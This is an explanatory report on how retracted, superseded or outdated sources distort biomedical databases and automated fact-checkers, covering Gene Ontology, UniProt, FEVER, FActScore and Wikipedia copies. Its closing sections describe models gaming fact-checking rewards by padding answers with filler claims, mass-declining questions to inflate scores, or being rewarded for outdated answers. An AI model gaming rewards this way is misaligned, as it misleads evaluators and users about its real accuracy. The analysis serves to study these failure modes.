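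Saini and Saxena also tested whether unreliable papers pass from SemMedDB into mediKanren, a medical AI system that reasons over stored relations to suggest new uses for existing drugs. They used papers from predatory journals, which charge authors to publish and do little or no peer review. For most of 25 medical topics, they gave one prototype 100 rows of data from predatory journals and 100 from other journals. Papers from predatory journals appeared in its answers on every topic, and for some queries they were the only support. The test can't show how often this happens in normal use, because half of the input was chosen from predatory journals. A second prototype that searched complete databases also returned such papers, which confirms that mediKanren did not filter them out.

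They did not check mediKanren's answers for retracted papers. They expected the same result, since the program picks up any publication that matches a query. Retracted papers should be easier to exclude than papers from predatory journals, because PubMed labels each retracted paper, while researchers have not agreed on a definition of a predatory journal.

### Deleting a record or marking it as rejected

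Deleting a bad record stops a fact-checker from relying on it, but it can also remove the only sign that a curator has already assessed the paper. *The Confidence Information Ontology* (Bastian, Chibucos and colleagues, 2015) explains that someone who finds the original article and doesn't know about the retraction may think curators haven't assessed it yet, and that a curator who makes this mistake may add the finding again.

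Bastian and colleagues don't report a case in which this happened, and a curator who checks PubMed should see the retraction label. The danger is greater when a record was wrong because a curator misread a sound paper. That paper has no retraction notice, so once the record is gone, a later curator could misread it in the same way.

Deleted records can also return without anyone rereading the paper. Gene Ontology, a project that catalogues what genes do, combines annotations from many groups. Each annotation links a gene product to a function and cites the evidence. In a post about a paper with nonsensical AI-generated images, Gene Ontology says it automatically filters annotations based on retracted papers out of every release. One of its quality reports lists four such annotations, submitted by three of 47 sources. The filter doesn't delete them from the contributors' own files, so the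 project has to exclude them again each time.

Bastian and colleagues propose keeping the record and marking it "rejected". The term comes from a draft ontology that gives curators standard terms for how confident they are in an annotation. A curator rates each piece of evidence as high, medium or low confidence, or rejects it because the paper was retracted or because the authors or the curator made a mistake. A program can then combine the ratings into a summary and leave out anything rejected.

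Suppose two papers support the claim that a protein has a certain function, one rated high confidence and the other medium. Under one rule that Bastian and colleagues suggest, the summary takes the better rating, so overall confidence is high. If a journal retracts the stronger paper, the curator changes its rating to "rejected", and the summary falls to medium confidence, based on a single piece of evidence. The claim remains, and the history shows why its support weakened. If the retracted paper had been the only source, no usable evidence would remain.

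A rejected annotation means only that a particular piece of evidence should no longer count, not that the claim is false. To record that a protein lacks a function, curators instead add "NOT" to an annotation. They can also record that two sources disagree. A fact-checker that finds only rejected evidence should therefore call the claim unsupported. If it called the claim contradicted, it could reject a finding that later turns out to be correct.

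Marking a rejected record also carries a risk that deleting it avoids, because the mark works only if programs read it. A developer might copy the genes and functions from a database but leave out the column of confidence ratings. Rejected records in the copy would then look valid, and a checker using the copy would accept them.

The Immune Epitope Database, or IEDB, avoids this by separating what curators see from what it publishes. It collects experiments on the parts of molecules that the immune system recognises, and it typically removes about two retracted articles a year. The steps are:

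1. An administrator runs a job that compares the database with PubMed and lists any retracted articles still in use.
2. Staff write a short database script that copies basic information about each affected experiment to a table of deleted experiments, with the reason for deletion.
3. The script changes the article's status to "rejected" and adds an entry to its history, which curators can see.
4. A nightly job removes the article's data from the version used to build the public website, and the next weekly build removes it from the site.

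In one example, three experiments came from one retracted article, and the table of deleted experiments lists each with the reason "retracted by PubMed". Curators can see from the table that the team has dealt with the article, and users of the current website no longer get its data. Groups that downloaded the data earlier still have the experiments and have to update their copies.

Reactome keeps a history differently, with a tool that Ragueneau and colleagues say lets users follow changes to its annotations over time. A developer with an old copy could use it to find out what has changed. Tracking these changes also matters for Reactome's own chatbot, released in February 2025, which retrieves information from the database and answers with links to the sources. A citation makes an answer look well supported, even if the cited record rests on a retracted paper.

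All of these automatic checks work only if a retraction has been published. Bastian and colleagues mention that false statements about the protein SIRT5 kept appearing in new papers because early laboratory studies had been incomplete. A curator who knew the later research could mark the old evidence as rejected, but a script that searches for retractions would not find it.

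## Superseded findings in gene-function databases

When later work replaces a finding, the old paper remains in good standing, and its measurements may be sound. SIRT5, the protein that Bastian and colleagues mention, is a well-documented example because curators at UniProt, a large public protein database, published an account of how they corrected its records.

### How SIRT5 got the wrong function

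SIRT5 is one of seven enzymes in mammals called sirtuins. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) explains that SIRT1, SIRT2 and SIRT3 are strong deacetylases, which remove small chemical tags called acetyl groups from proteins. Databases assigned the same function to the other sirtuins because their sequences are similar.

Two experiments seemed to confirm this for SIRT5. In 2008, one team reported that the human protein removed acetyl groups in the test tube. In 2009, another team found that SIRT5 activates CPS1, an enzyme that helps mice clear ammonia from the blood, and that it could remove acetyl groups from CPS1 in the test tube. The team concluded that SIRT5 activates CPS1 by removing these groups, but had not shown that the removal caused the activation.

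Two independent studies in late 2011 suggested a different function. The pocket that holds an acetyl group in SIRT2 is much larger in SIRT5 and can fit bulkier, negatively charged groups. The most likely candidates in cells were malonyl and succinyl groups, which nobody had known were attached to proteins in this way. Researchers made short protein fragments carrying these groups, and SIRT5 removed the groups efficiently.

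Researchers then re-examined CPS1. In mice without SIRT5, fasting no longer activated the enzyme and ammonia built up in the blood, as the 2009 team had reported. But acetyl levels in these mice were normal, while succinyl levels had risen sharply. If SIRT5's function were to remove acetyl groups, acetyl levels should have risen instead.

None of this gave a journal reason to retract the earlier papers. The link to CPS1 was correct, and the test-tube results may reflect a weak activity that plays no part in living animals. A fact-checker would have to accept one claim from the 2009 paper, that SIRT5 activates CPS1, and reject another, that it does so by removing acetyl groups.

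A checker with a copy of the databases from early 2011 would also have had trouble with the correct claim. Gene Ontology did not yet have terms for the new activities, so a program that translates claims into Gene Ontology terms could not have expressed it.

### How the curators rewrote the records

Three key papers were enough for UniProt's curators to redo the human and mouse SIRT5 records and correct several others. They made these changes:

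- The human SIRT5 entry now described the removal of malonyl and succinyl groups. It still mentioned the deacetylase activity, with a note that this may not occur in living organisms.
- The mouse CPS1 entry gained a warning that SIRT5 does not remove acetyl groups from CPS1 in the living animal.
- In Gene Ontology, the curators added "NOT" to SIRT5's annotation for protein deacetylation and proposed four new terms for its newly discovered activities.
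- In 28 entries, they added the positions where malonyl or succinyl groups attach to the protein.

Poux and colleagues argue that a database should state clearly when earlier research turns out to be wrong. Someone who finds the 2009 paper can then see that the curators know about it and why they disagree with its explanation. A program that copies the Gene Ontology annotation but drops the "NOT" would record the opposite of what the curators meant.

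### Why papers went on reporting the old function

New papers continued to describe SIRT5 as a deacetylase after 2011, and some reported new experiments rather than only repeating an old citation. Poux and colleagues discuss a 2012 study that reported SIRT5 removing acetyl groups from another enzyme, urate oxidase. The study relied on test-tube experiments and an antibody meant to detect acetyl groups, but the antibody also reacted to some of the other groups that SIRT5 might remove. The study acknowledged this problem and still concluded that SIRT5 was a deacetylase.

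UniProt's curators first decided to leave the study out, then included it to warn users about its weakness. A fact-checker that counts supporting papers would not see that warning. It would find a growing number of papers supporting the old function, some of them newer than the correction, so preferring the most recent source would not help either.

The discovery also cast doubt on older results about other proteins. Some sites recorded as carrying acetyl groups may carry malonyl or succinyl groups instead, but Poux and colleagues say nobody can reassess them without new evidence. Those records remain in the databases, with no contradicting paper for a curator to find.

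### Copying function between similar proteins

Few proteins have been studied as closely as SIRT5. UniProt holds over 250 million protein sequences, and fewer than 0.1% have had their function tested by experiment, according to Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*. Programs fill in much of the rest by copying functions from similar proteins. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 99% of the more than 200 million Gene Ontology annotations were automatic in November 2013.

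Copying function labels between proteins with similar sequences works because such proteins often do similar things, but it failed for SIRT5. Its relatives were deacetylases, so databases labelled it as one too, which made the weak experimental evidence for that function look more convincing. Poux and colleagues mention another error, in which a curator entered the wrong function in UniProt based on their reading of an incomplete study. The error stayed there for 20 years and spread to other databases.

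The same mechanism can spread a correction. UniProt keeps its manually reviewed entries in a section called Swiss-Prot and its automatically annotated ones in another called TrEMBL. After correcting SIRT5, the curators wrote a rule for its close relatives in TrEMBL. The rule works in three steps:

1. A program compares a protein's sequence with a profile of the SIRT5 family to decide whether it belongs.
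2. If it does, the program checks for the particular amino acids that hold malonyl and succinyl groups in place.
3. A protein that has them is labelled as removing those two groups. One that lacks them gets only the broader label "deacylase", which doesn't specify the group.

The second step exists because a relative of SIRT5 in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* lacks those amino acids and removes longer fatty-acid groups instead. Copying the human protein's full description to it would have created a new error.

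This one rule updated more than 3,000 entries. If the curators had written it in 2010 from the evidence available then, it could have spread the deacetylase label just as widely. A fact-checker that searched those entries would have found thousands in agreement, all derived from experiments on a handful of proteins. To judge how well supported the label was, it would have had to count the original experiments.

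Rules can also find errors in bulk. From 2010, Gene Ontology restricted some terms to certain groups of organisms. A mammalian protein, for example, could no longer be linked to a structure found only in fungi. Huntley and colleagues report that the first round of these checks found and corrected about 1.6 million wrong annotations. But the checks catch only functions that are impossible for a species. They would have missed the SIRT5 error, because removing acetyl groups is a normal function for a human protein.

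### How missing annotations hide a real result

Outdated annotations can also affect conclusions about a whole experiment. A study of gene activity may produce a list of hundreds of genes that differ between patients and healthy people. To find out what the genes have in common, researchers run an enrichment test, which looks for functions that appear on the list more often than chance would explain. Klopfenstein, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GOATOOLS*, describe the usual procedure:

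1. For each Gene Ontology term, the program counts how many genes on the list carry it and how many carry it in a background set, such as all the genes in the genome.
2. It calculates the p-value, the probability that a random list of the same length would contain at least that many.
3. It adjusts for the number of terms tested, because some will look significant by luck when a program tests thousands.
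4. It reports the terms that remain below a threshold, often 5%.

Suppose an organism has 1,000 genes and an experiment picks out 50 of them. Forty of the 1,000 are involved in inflammation, and eight of those are among the 50, four times as many as chance would predict. An old database labels only ten of the 40 as inflammation genes, including two of the eight.

| Inflammation genes (invented figures) | Complete annotations | Old annotations |
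|---|---|---|
| Labelled among all 1,000 genes | 40 | 10 |
| Expected by chance among the 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Found among the 50 | 8 | 2 |
| p-value before adjustment | 0.0005 | 0.085 |

Both databases show the same fourfold excess, but in the old one it rests on two genes, which are too few to rule out luck. If the researcher tests 50 terms and uses the simplest adjustment, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, the complete database still gives a significant result (adjusted p = 0.025) and the old one does not. The researcher using the old database sees no sign of inflammation in the results because 30 labels are missing, even though the database contains no false statement about inflammation.

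In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (2018), Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues tested 967 genes whose activity changes during influenza, using yearly versions of Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. Scientists had known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, an immune signalling protein, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" should have been significant. The term did not exist until March 2008, and up to 2011 only 15 genes carried it, two of them on the influenza list. In 2012 the number rose to 87, and the term became significant for the first time.

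The missing knowledge was about 30 years old by then, so a finding that is absent from a database isn't necessarily new. Tomczak and colleagues suspect curators caught up because the 2009 H1N1 pandemic had led to much more influenza research. Coverage is also uneven across genes. In 2015, excluding automatic annotations, 16% of human protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations and about a third had none. A checker that relies on such a database will reject more correct claims about obscure genes than about well-known ones.

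### DAVID's seven years without an update

DAVID, a free website that runs enrichment tests, is one of the most widely used tools of its kind. Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis report in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data* (2018) that DAVID had more than 32,000 citations by May 2018, even though it had once gone nearly seven years without updating its Gene Ontology annotations.

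Anyone who looked could find out that DAVID was out of date. In *Is the DAVID knowledgebase not updated any more?*, a post on the bioinformatics forum Biostars, a user named Christian pointed out that the site listed its last update as September 2009. A question about updates, posted on DAVID's own forum in November 2013, had gone unanswered. After the update came, a commenter in the Biostars thread *Finally the much awaited DAVID update has taken place* wrote that the site's .gov address had misled many people into thinking somebody was maintaining it.

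In *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis*, Wadi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 3,900 publications from 2015 and found that 67% cited outdated enrichment software. This software detected only 26% of the biological processes and pathways that current resources identified.

Researchers may not know how old their annotations are, because a tool's version number does not always show their age. A highly cited 2020 paper mapped which human proteins interact with those of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Chen, Takes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology and its Impact*, found that the 2020 paper's enrichment tests had used annotations from 2017. The 2020 paper reported the version of the analysis tool but not of the annotations.

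Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with annotations from March 2020 and September 2023 and compared the 20 highest-ranked terms for each of 17 viral proteins. Their overlap scores imply that, for the median protein, 15 of the 20 original terms remained with the 2020 annotations and 11 with the 2023 ones. Nsp9 changed most, keeping 13 terms with the 2020 annotations but only one with the 2023 ones. (The paper's text dates the loss of 19 terms to 2020, but its table of scores puts it in 2023.) Using three-year-old annotations therefore changed the original results only moderately for most proteins, and much of the later difference came from annotations not yet available in 2020.

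### Whether newer annotations give better answers

Wadi and colleagues calculated their 26% figure by treating the current results as correct. Jacobson and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they are. They ran an enrichment test twice on each of 2,573 published gene lists, most of them more than nine years old, once with annotations from around the list's publication date and once with those from January 2018. The average number of significant terms rose from 21 to 110.

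The old annotations thus produced about 19% as many terms as the new ones, even though these lists were not tied to any particular outdated tool. This figure compares numbers of terms, whereas Wadi and colleagues measured overlap, but it suggests that most of what DAVID's users missed came from the general growth of Gene Ontology. Some of that growth was real knowledge, as in the influenza case, and some came from splitting broad terms into narrower ones, so one biological signal can now appear as a dozen similar results. Jacobson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the longer lists are more informative, and suggest that an earlier, simpler version might sometimes serve researchers better.

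They also tested whether old and new results still resembled each other. They counted a gene list as stable if its two sets of results overlapped more than 95% of randomly matched pairs from different publications did. Overall, 53% of the lists passed, with a clear decline by age:

| Time since publication | Lists with stable results |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 71% |
| 10–12 years | 55% |
| 12–16 years | 38% |

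Results can pass this test and still differ greatly. Tomczak and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 104 sets of disease genes, partly because they used the raw overlap, which is the number of terms found both times divided by the number found at either time. That measure falls whenever the newer list is longer. If a new list of 110 terms included all 21 old ones, the overlap would be only 19%.

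Annotations can also disappear and return. Jacobson and colleagues tracked annotations of the human gene ACTC1, which makes a protein in heart muscle. An automatic annotation linking it to apoptosis, a form of cell death, appeared and disappeared several times in 2007 and 2008. In June 2008, a version reviewed by a curator replaced it and lasted until December 2017, when it also disappeared. If asked whether ACTC1 is involved in apoptosis, a fact-checker would have given different answers depending on the month of its database snapshot.

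Chen and colleagues found that between the June and July 2016 releases, Gene Ontology removed 89,743 human annotations, nearly a fifth of the total, and added only 260. Most of the loss came from a decision to drop annotations for proteins that no curator had reviewed.

Huntley and colleagues, who work on UniProt's annotations, warn that a removed annotation was not necessarily wrong. Curators often replace an annotation with a more specific one. A protein that promotes one form of apoptosis is still involved in apoptosis, so a checker should also look at the broader terms above each annotation. Annotations can also disappear for administrative reasons. In April 2013, about 125,000 automatic plant annotations dropped out of UniProt's file because the group that supplied them had paused its work on some species. They were missing until July, and a checker using a snapshot from May would have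 continued to lack them after that.

More recently, Gene Ontology has been shrinking. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports that the project added 768 terms in about three years and removed 4,173, roughly a tenth of the total. Many of the removed terms were redundant or too narrow, and the consortium says one of users' most common complaints is the number of similar terms in their enrichment results. This supports Jacobson and colleagues' suspicion that part of the earlier growth was clutter. Over the same period, annotations backed by experiments grew by 12%, so an old copy of the database lacks newer experimental findings and also contains terms the project has since removed.

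The consortium asks researchers to state which release they used, so that others can repeat the analysis. The same information matters when developers use the database to train AI. The consortium describes rBio, a biology model from the philanthropic Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Its training uses Gene Ontology as a "soft verifier" that rewards answers in line with recorded biology. If such a system marks an answer wrong because the database has no matching annotation, the model learns to avoid correct statements that curators have not yet recorded. In 2018, Jacobson and colleagues warned against treating any version as a gold standard and urged caution in using the annotations as a target when developing algorithms.

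## Fact-checkers that rely on a copy of Wikipedia

Automated fact-checkers often compare claims about people, places and events with Wikipedia. Volunteers correct the live site every day, but many checkers search a copy downloaded on a particular date, which lets different teams test their systems against the same text. FEVER, a collection of test claims from 2018, and FActScore, a 2023 tool for scoring biographies, made this normal practice.

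### FEVER's three verdicts

Early fact-checking programs had few examples to learn from. One competition with 50 teams used only 300 claims. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provided 185,445, all based on a copy of English Wikipedia from June 2017. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages and rewrote them as short claims. They altered many of these, for example by negating them or replacing one country with another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then searched Wikipedia introductions for evidence and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info".

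These labels record whether a claim agrees with Wikipedia, which isn't always the same as being true. The instructions told claim writers that some sentences might be inaccurate and that checking them was not their job. The guidelines also called the work "time-insensitive", so annotators could mark "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" as supported, although he had died in 2012. They could refute such a claim only if it named a period, as in "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013". A program trained on these labels therefore has few examples from which to learn to check when a claim was true.

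The guidelines covered Wikipedia's omissions more carefully. If a page described Shakira as a Colombian singer, annotators were not supposed to refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. They also had to treat lists of films as incomplete. To refute a claim that someone appeared in a film, they needed positive evidence, such as a birth date after the film's release. Otherwise, they were to label the claim "not enough info".

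### FActScore's two verdicts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, wanted to score whole biographies, which mix true and false statements. Their formula for one biography is:

score = S / T

S is the number of atomic facts that the chosen source supports, and T is the total. A model's score is the average over all the biographies it writes, leaving out any it declines to write.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative to a source that users trust, and they chose Wikipedia. They first had human annotators check biographies of 183 people, written by three AI systems. The instructions read, "If the information is not in Wikipedia, click Not-supported," and told annotators to ignore other sources and anything they already knew. Min and colleagues did not keep FEVER's third verdict, so claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it never mentions counted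 the same.

Min and colleagues examined a sample of 30 claims that annotators had marked as not supported, all from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were marked as not supported because a page did not mention something that Min and colleagues thought it would have mentioned if true. One of the seven was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's mentions. Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators would have labelled this claim "not enough info" unless they found positive evidence against it.

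The annotators used the live site, but the automatic version of FActScore searches a copy dated 1 April 2023. That was close to the end of the annotation work, so the copy's age hardly mattered at the time. A developer who uses it in December 2026 is checking claims against text more than three and a half years old. The splitting step can also produce facts that depend on the date without stating one. For instance, one of the examples given to the splitting model is "She currently stars in Love and Destiny", from a sentence about a television series that premiered in 2019.

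Min and colleagues checked whether gaps in Wikipedia were distorting the scores. They took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all written by ChatGPT about little-known people, and searched the web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books listed. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information. But with a sample of only 30, the true share of such claims that were wrongly failed could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

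### Retracted papers cited on Wikipedia

A fact-checker that relies on Wikipedia can also accept claims it should reject, because some of Wikipedia's statements rest on retracted research. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers across 900 pages of English Wikipedia. They checked the pages' revision histories to see when editors had added each citation and whether the text mentioned the retraction.

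Editors added 608 of the citations before the retraction and another 237 after it without mentioning it in the text, together 71.6% of the total. For the other 336, editors noted the retraction from the start. Shi and colleagues suspect that the editors who added the 237 worked from PDFs saved before the retraction or copied references from other papers, and so never saw the publisher's warning.

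By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 problem citations and added a warning to 103. The remaining 278, or about a third, still had no warning in the text. To measure the delay, Shi and colleagues started counting once a paper was both retracted and on the page. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, with large differences between fields:

| Field of the retracted paper | Citations | Median time to correction |
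|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |

RetractionBot, a program that adds a notice to the page's reference list, sped up correction the most. After a notice appeared, editors corrected citations at 2.34 times the rate for citations without one, after adjustment for other differences. Editors were also faster to correct citations to papers that were free to read, had been called controversial on the page from the start, or had attracted more attention on Twitter, and slower when other researchers had cited the paper often. The number of people who had edited the page made no clear difference. The bot did not flag citations at random, so it may not have caused the whole difference, but the result suggests that editors act on a retraction once someone points it out.

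Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a warning in the article's text. A notice in the reference list was not enough. This standard suits automatic checkers, because a checker that stores only the text of each article would lose RetractionBot's notice. It may seem strict for human readers, who can look at the references.

Using a dated copy adds to the delay. Suppose a journal retracted a paper in January 2020 that Wikipedia already cited. If editors took the median time to correct the page, they would finish in September 2023, five months after the copy that FActScore uses was made. That copy would go on supporting the retracted claim for as long as anyone used it.

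Such citations are rare, however. In a separate count, Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia cited 538 retracted papers and nearly 1.6 million others, or about 3.4 retracted papers in every 10,000. That is lower than the 6.0 per 10,000 in PubMed, although PubMed covers only biomedicine. But retracted health papers were 3.4 times as likely as other health papers to be cited on Wikipedia.

None of these figures measures the rate of false acceptance. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true, as in the lung cancer example earlier. An editor may also remove the citation but leave a false sentence in place, which would count as a correction in this study.

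### True claims that Wikipedia lacks

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, by Pratuat Amatya and three colleagues, provides a direct comparison for false rejection. They had language models write biographies of people from the FActScore test set, then checked the same claims twice with the same judging model. They gave it up to ten web search results for each claim the first time, and short passages from the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia the second time.

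Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. For the base model, Llama 3.1 8B without extra training, the average score fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Amatya and colleagues also report how often the two checks agreed, and from this one can work out roughly what happened to the 27.6 claims in an average biography:

| Claims per biography (approximate) | Supported by web search | Not supported by web search |
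|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 5 | 0.5 |
| Not supported by Wikipedia | 7 | 15 |

The Wikipedia checker thus rejected about 22 claims per biography, and web search supported seven of them, or nearly a third. (Dividing the supported claims by 27.6 gives higher scores than 0.351 and 0.140 because the published scores are averages in which a biography with few claims counts as much as one with many.)

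Web pages contain errors, so support on the web doesn't prove that a claim is true. The human audit described earlier doesn't settle this either, because the annotators judged only whether the evidence they were shown supported the claim, without using their own knowledge. They confirmed only 65% of the web-based checker's rejections, which means that the judging model often rejected claims that its evidence supported. If the same rate held for the about 15 claims per biography that web search did not support, the search results actually supported about five of them.

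The corresponding figure for the Wikipedia checker, 78%, looks better. But this audit counts rejecting a true claim as correct if Wikipedia never mentions the claim, even though a user would be wrongly told to reject it.

The choice of source also affected which models looked best. Amatya and colleagues compared the base model with five versions trained to be more accurate. Two of these, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the base model with web search and above it with Wikipedia. Switching the source lowered scores by about 20 points, far more than the differences between most of the models. However, switching doesn't always change the ranking. In another test, a model called FactAlign beat the model it was built on by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 points with a Wikipedia copy from December 2021.

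### What a two-way score hides

*LLMpedia*, the study in which a model wrote a million encyclopedia articles from memory, shows how much it matters when a checker has no third verdict for unsettled claims. Besides Wikipedia, Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. The table's second row repeats the result given earlier, and the other rows give three more comparisons. The last column adds the contradicted and unsettled claims together, as a two-way checker would.

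| Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled | Failed by a two-way checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia subjects, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Random subjects that have a Wikipedia article, against Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| Random subjects, against the selected websites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 43.5% |
| Subjects with no Wikipedia article, against the selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 42.4% |

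The share of failed claims triples from the first row to the third, while the share of contradicted claims stays near 1%. The three-way figures show only that the sources support or contradict fewer of the model's claims about ordinary subjects than about famous ones. A reader who saw only the last column might think that the model makes three times as many errors about ordinary subjects.

Even the 1.2% may be slightly too high. A person reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and classed only 24 claims as contradicted, rather than 33.

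Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the low share of supported claims reflects poor coverage, not hallucination. As evidence, they count only the claims that are either supported or contradicted. For random subjects, 97.1% of these claims are supported, and the share hardly falls as the subjects become more obscure.

That conclusion holds only if the unsettled claims are about as accurate as the settled ones, which is doubtful. A short article about an obscure person contradicts very little, so invented details about that person are the hardest to catch. Most of them will end up as unsettled, and the 97.1% leaves out unsettled claims.

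If the verdicts are right, between 68.4% and 98.8% of the claims were true. The other studies offer a rough way to narrow this range. Min and colleagues found support elsewhere for 10% of the claims that Wikipedia lacked, and the figures from Amatya and colleagues imply about 32%. Applying these rates to the unsettled claims would raise the supported share from 68.4% to between 71% and 78%. Both rates come from weaker models writing about people, so gpt-5-mini may have done better, and some true claims leave no trace online. Still, these studies don't justify counting all the unsettled claims as true.

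### Poor coverage or an old copy?

A claim can be missing from a Wikipedia copy because editors never added it or because it became true after the copy was made. A newer copy fixes only the second problem.

The comparison by Amatya and colleagues can't separate the two, because the web is newer than the 2023 copy and also covers far more. The search method differed too, since the Wikipedia check used only the person's own article, and Wikipedia sometimes records a fact on another page. Min and colleagues give the example of Zamfir Arbore, whom Wikipedia lists as a staff member of the newspaper *Românul*, but only on the newspaper's page. A checker that reads only Arbore's page would reject the claim even if its copy were up to date.

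The age of the Wikipedia copy probably explains little of the gap in this case. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so few of its claims could be newer than a copy from that year, and most facts in a biography are much older.

The *LLMpedia* results also suggest that gaps in Wikipedia's coverage are a bigger problem than outdated copies. Saeed and Razniewski fetched articles from the live site between January and March 2026, after the release of the model they were testing, so an outdated copy can't explain why they were unable to settle 30.5% of the claims using Wikipedia. The share was less than half as large for the most-edited subjects, as one would expect if coverage were the main problem.

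Old copies can still cause problems. In both studies, the model's knowledge was about as old as the reference text or older. The copy's age matters more when the model has newer information, such as when a developer uses a 2023 copy to check a model trained in 2026 or one that can search the web.

To isolate the effect of the Wikipedia copy's age, researchers would have to run the same checker on the same claims, using copies of the same articles from different years. No published study seems to have done this, although three papers come close.

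*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) comes closest to measuring how a copy of Wikipedia goes out of date. It describes a dataset built from about 200 million revisions of Wikipedia pages, including every revision of the COVID-19 articles up to May 2020. For each edit, the dataset contains the changed sentences from before and after. A checker can therefore judge a claim against two versions of a sentence that differ by only one edit. This tests whether the checker responds to a change in its evidence, but doesn't measure how many errors build up across a whole copy in three or five years.

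*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examines the stored answers in five widely used tests of factual accuracy and reports that a considerable portion of the test items were out of date, which made the scores unreliable. This is clear evidence that age matters for lists of questions and answers, but it doesn't show the same for an encyclopedia that a program searches.

The third paper, *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019), shows that a copy can cause errors even when no fact has changed. It describes a test question whose stored answer was "low", from a sentence saying that Kenya "ranks low" on a corruption index. Editors later rewrote the sentence to say that Kenya has a high degree of corruption according to the index. The meaning is the same, but a system that reads the new version may answer "high", and a scoring program that compares words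 would mark it wrong. The paper therefore matches each set of questions with its own Wikipedia copy, from October 2017 for one set and December 2018 for another. This makes the scores fairer but ties each test to an ageing text.

An experiment on the age of a Wikipedia copy would have to separate such changes in wording from changes in fact. Karhade's figures showed that editors often reword the opening sentences of articles, so simply counting the differences between two copies would greatly exaggerate how much of the older one was out of date.

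### Using the score to train models

Errors in a score do more damage when developers train models on it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the score is the share of claims that a source supports, the model can raise it by becoming more accurate or in other ways.

One way a model can raise its score is to add easy claims. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of claims supported by web search and T is the total number of claims. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, and nine out of nine score 0.9, so a longer answer of the same accuracy scores higher. This works even if the source contains nothing about the question. When Amatya and colleagues asked their FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information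 about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for accuracy. It scored zero on a separate relevance check, but that check could add at most 0.1 to the reward.

About 36% of this model's biographies contained such filler. The other models that wrote long answers included it at least as often, so the reward may not have caused the habit, but it would not discourage it either.

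A model can also raise its score by saying less. The training method KnowRL gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability p can expect 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points for answering, so declining earns more points when p is below two thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 difficult questions. It declined 93% of them and answered two correctly, while the model it was built from declined 10% and answered nine correctly. The KnowRL model still scored higher, 5.7% compared with 2.0%, because the score ignored declined questions. FActScore also leaves out declined requests, so a model can raise that score in the same way.

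KnowRL's reward also includes a FActScore-style check against Wikipedia. On open-ended requests, this check gave no useful signal because it looked for a page with the same title as the question and found none. When Amatya and colleagues scored the biographies against Wikipedia, their KnowRL version did significantly worse than the base model.

None of the five training methods made the model substantially more accurate in these tests. The tests used one small model and shorter training than the original developers used, so the methods may work better at full scale.

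The formula creates another problem when the reward uses an old copy of Wikipedia. Suppose a model has written ten claims, nine of them supported, and could add the name of a company's chief executive. The company changed chief executives after the copy was made.

| What the model adds (invented example) | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The former chief executive | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 90% |
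| The current chief executive | 9 of 11 | 82% |

The outdated answer scores highest and the correct one lowest. If the copy still presents a retracted finding as valid, repeating the finding also scores highest and correctly denying it scores lowest. Amatya and colleagues did not test for outdated answers, so their results don't show how strongly this affects a trained model. A single nine-point difference may matter little among thousands of training examples, but the reward is wrong in the same way every time the subject comes up.

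Using three verdicts solves only part of the problem. A developer could leave unsettled claims out of the score and use S / (S + C), where S is the number of supported claims and C is the number of contradicted claims. The model would then lose no points for reporting a new discovery that Wikipedia doesn't mention. It would still lose points for correctly naming the current chief executive, because the copy lists someone else. Invented details would also go unpenalized if Wikipedia doesn't cover them, so a model could fill its answers about obscure people with fiction and keep a perfect score.

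## Ontologies used to check AI agents

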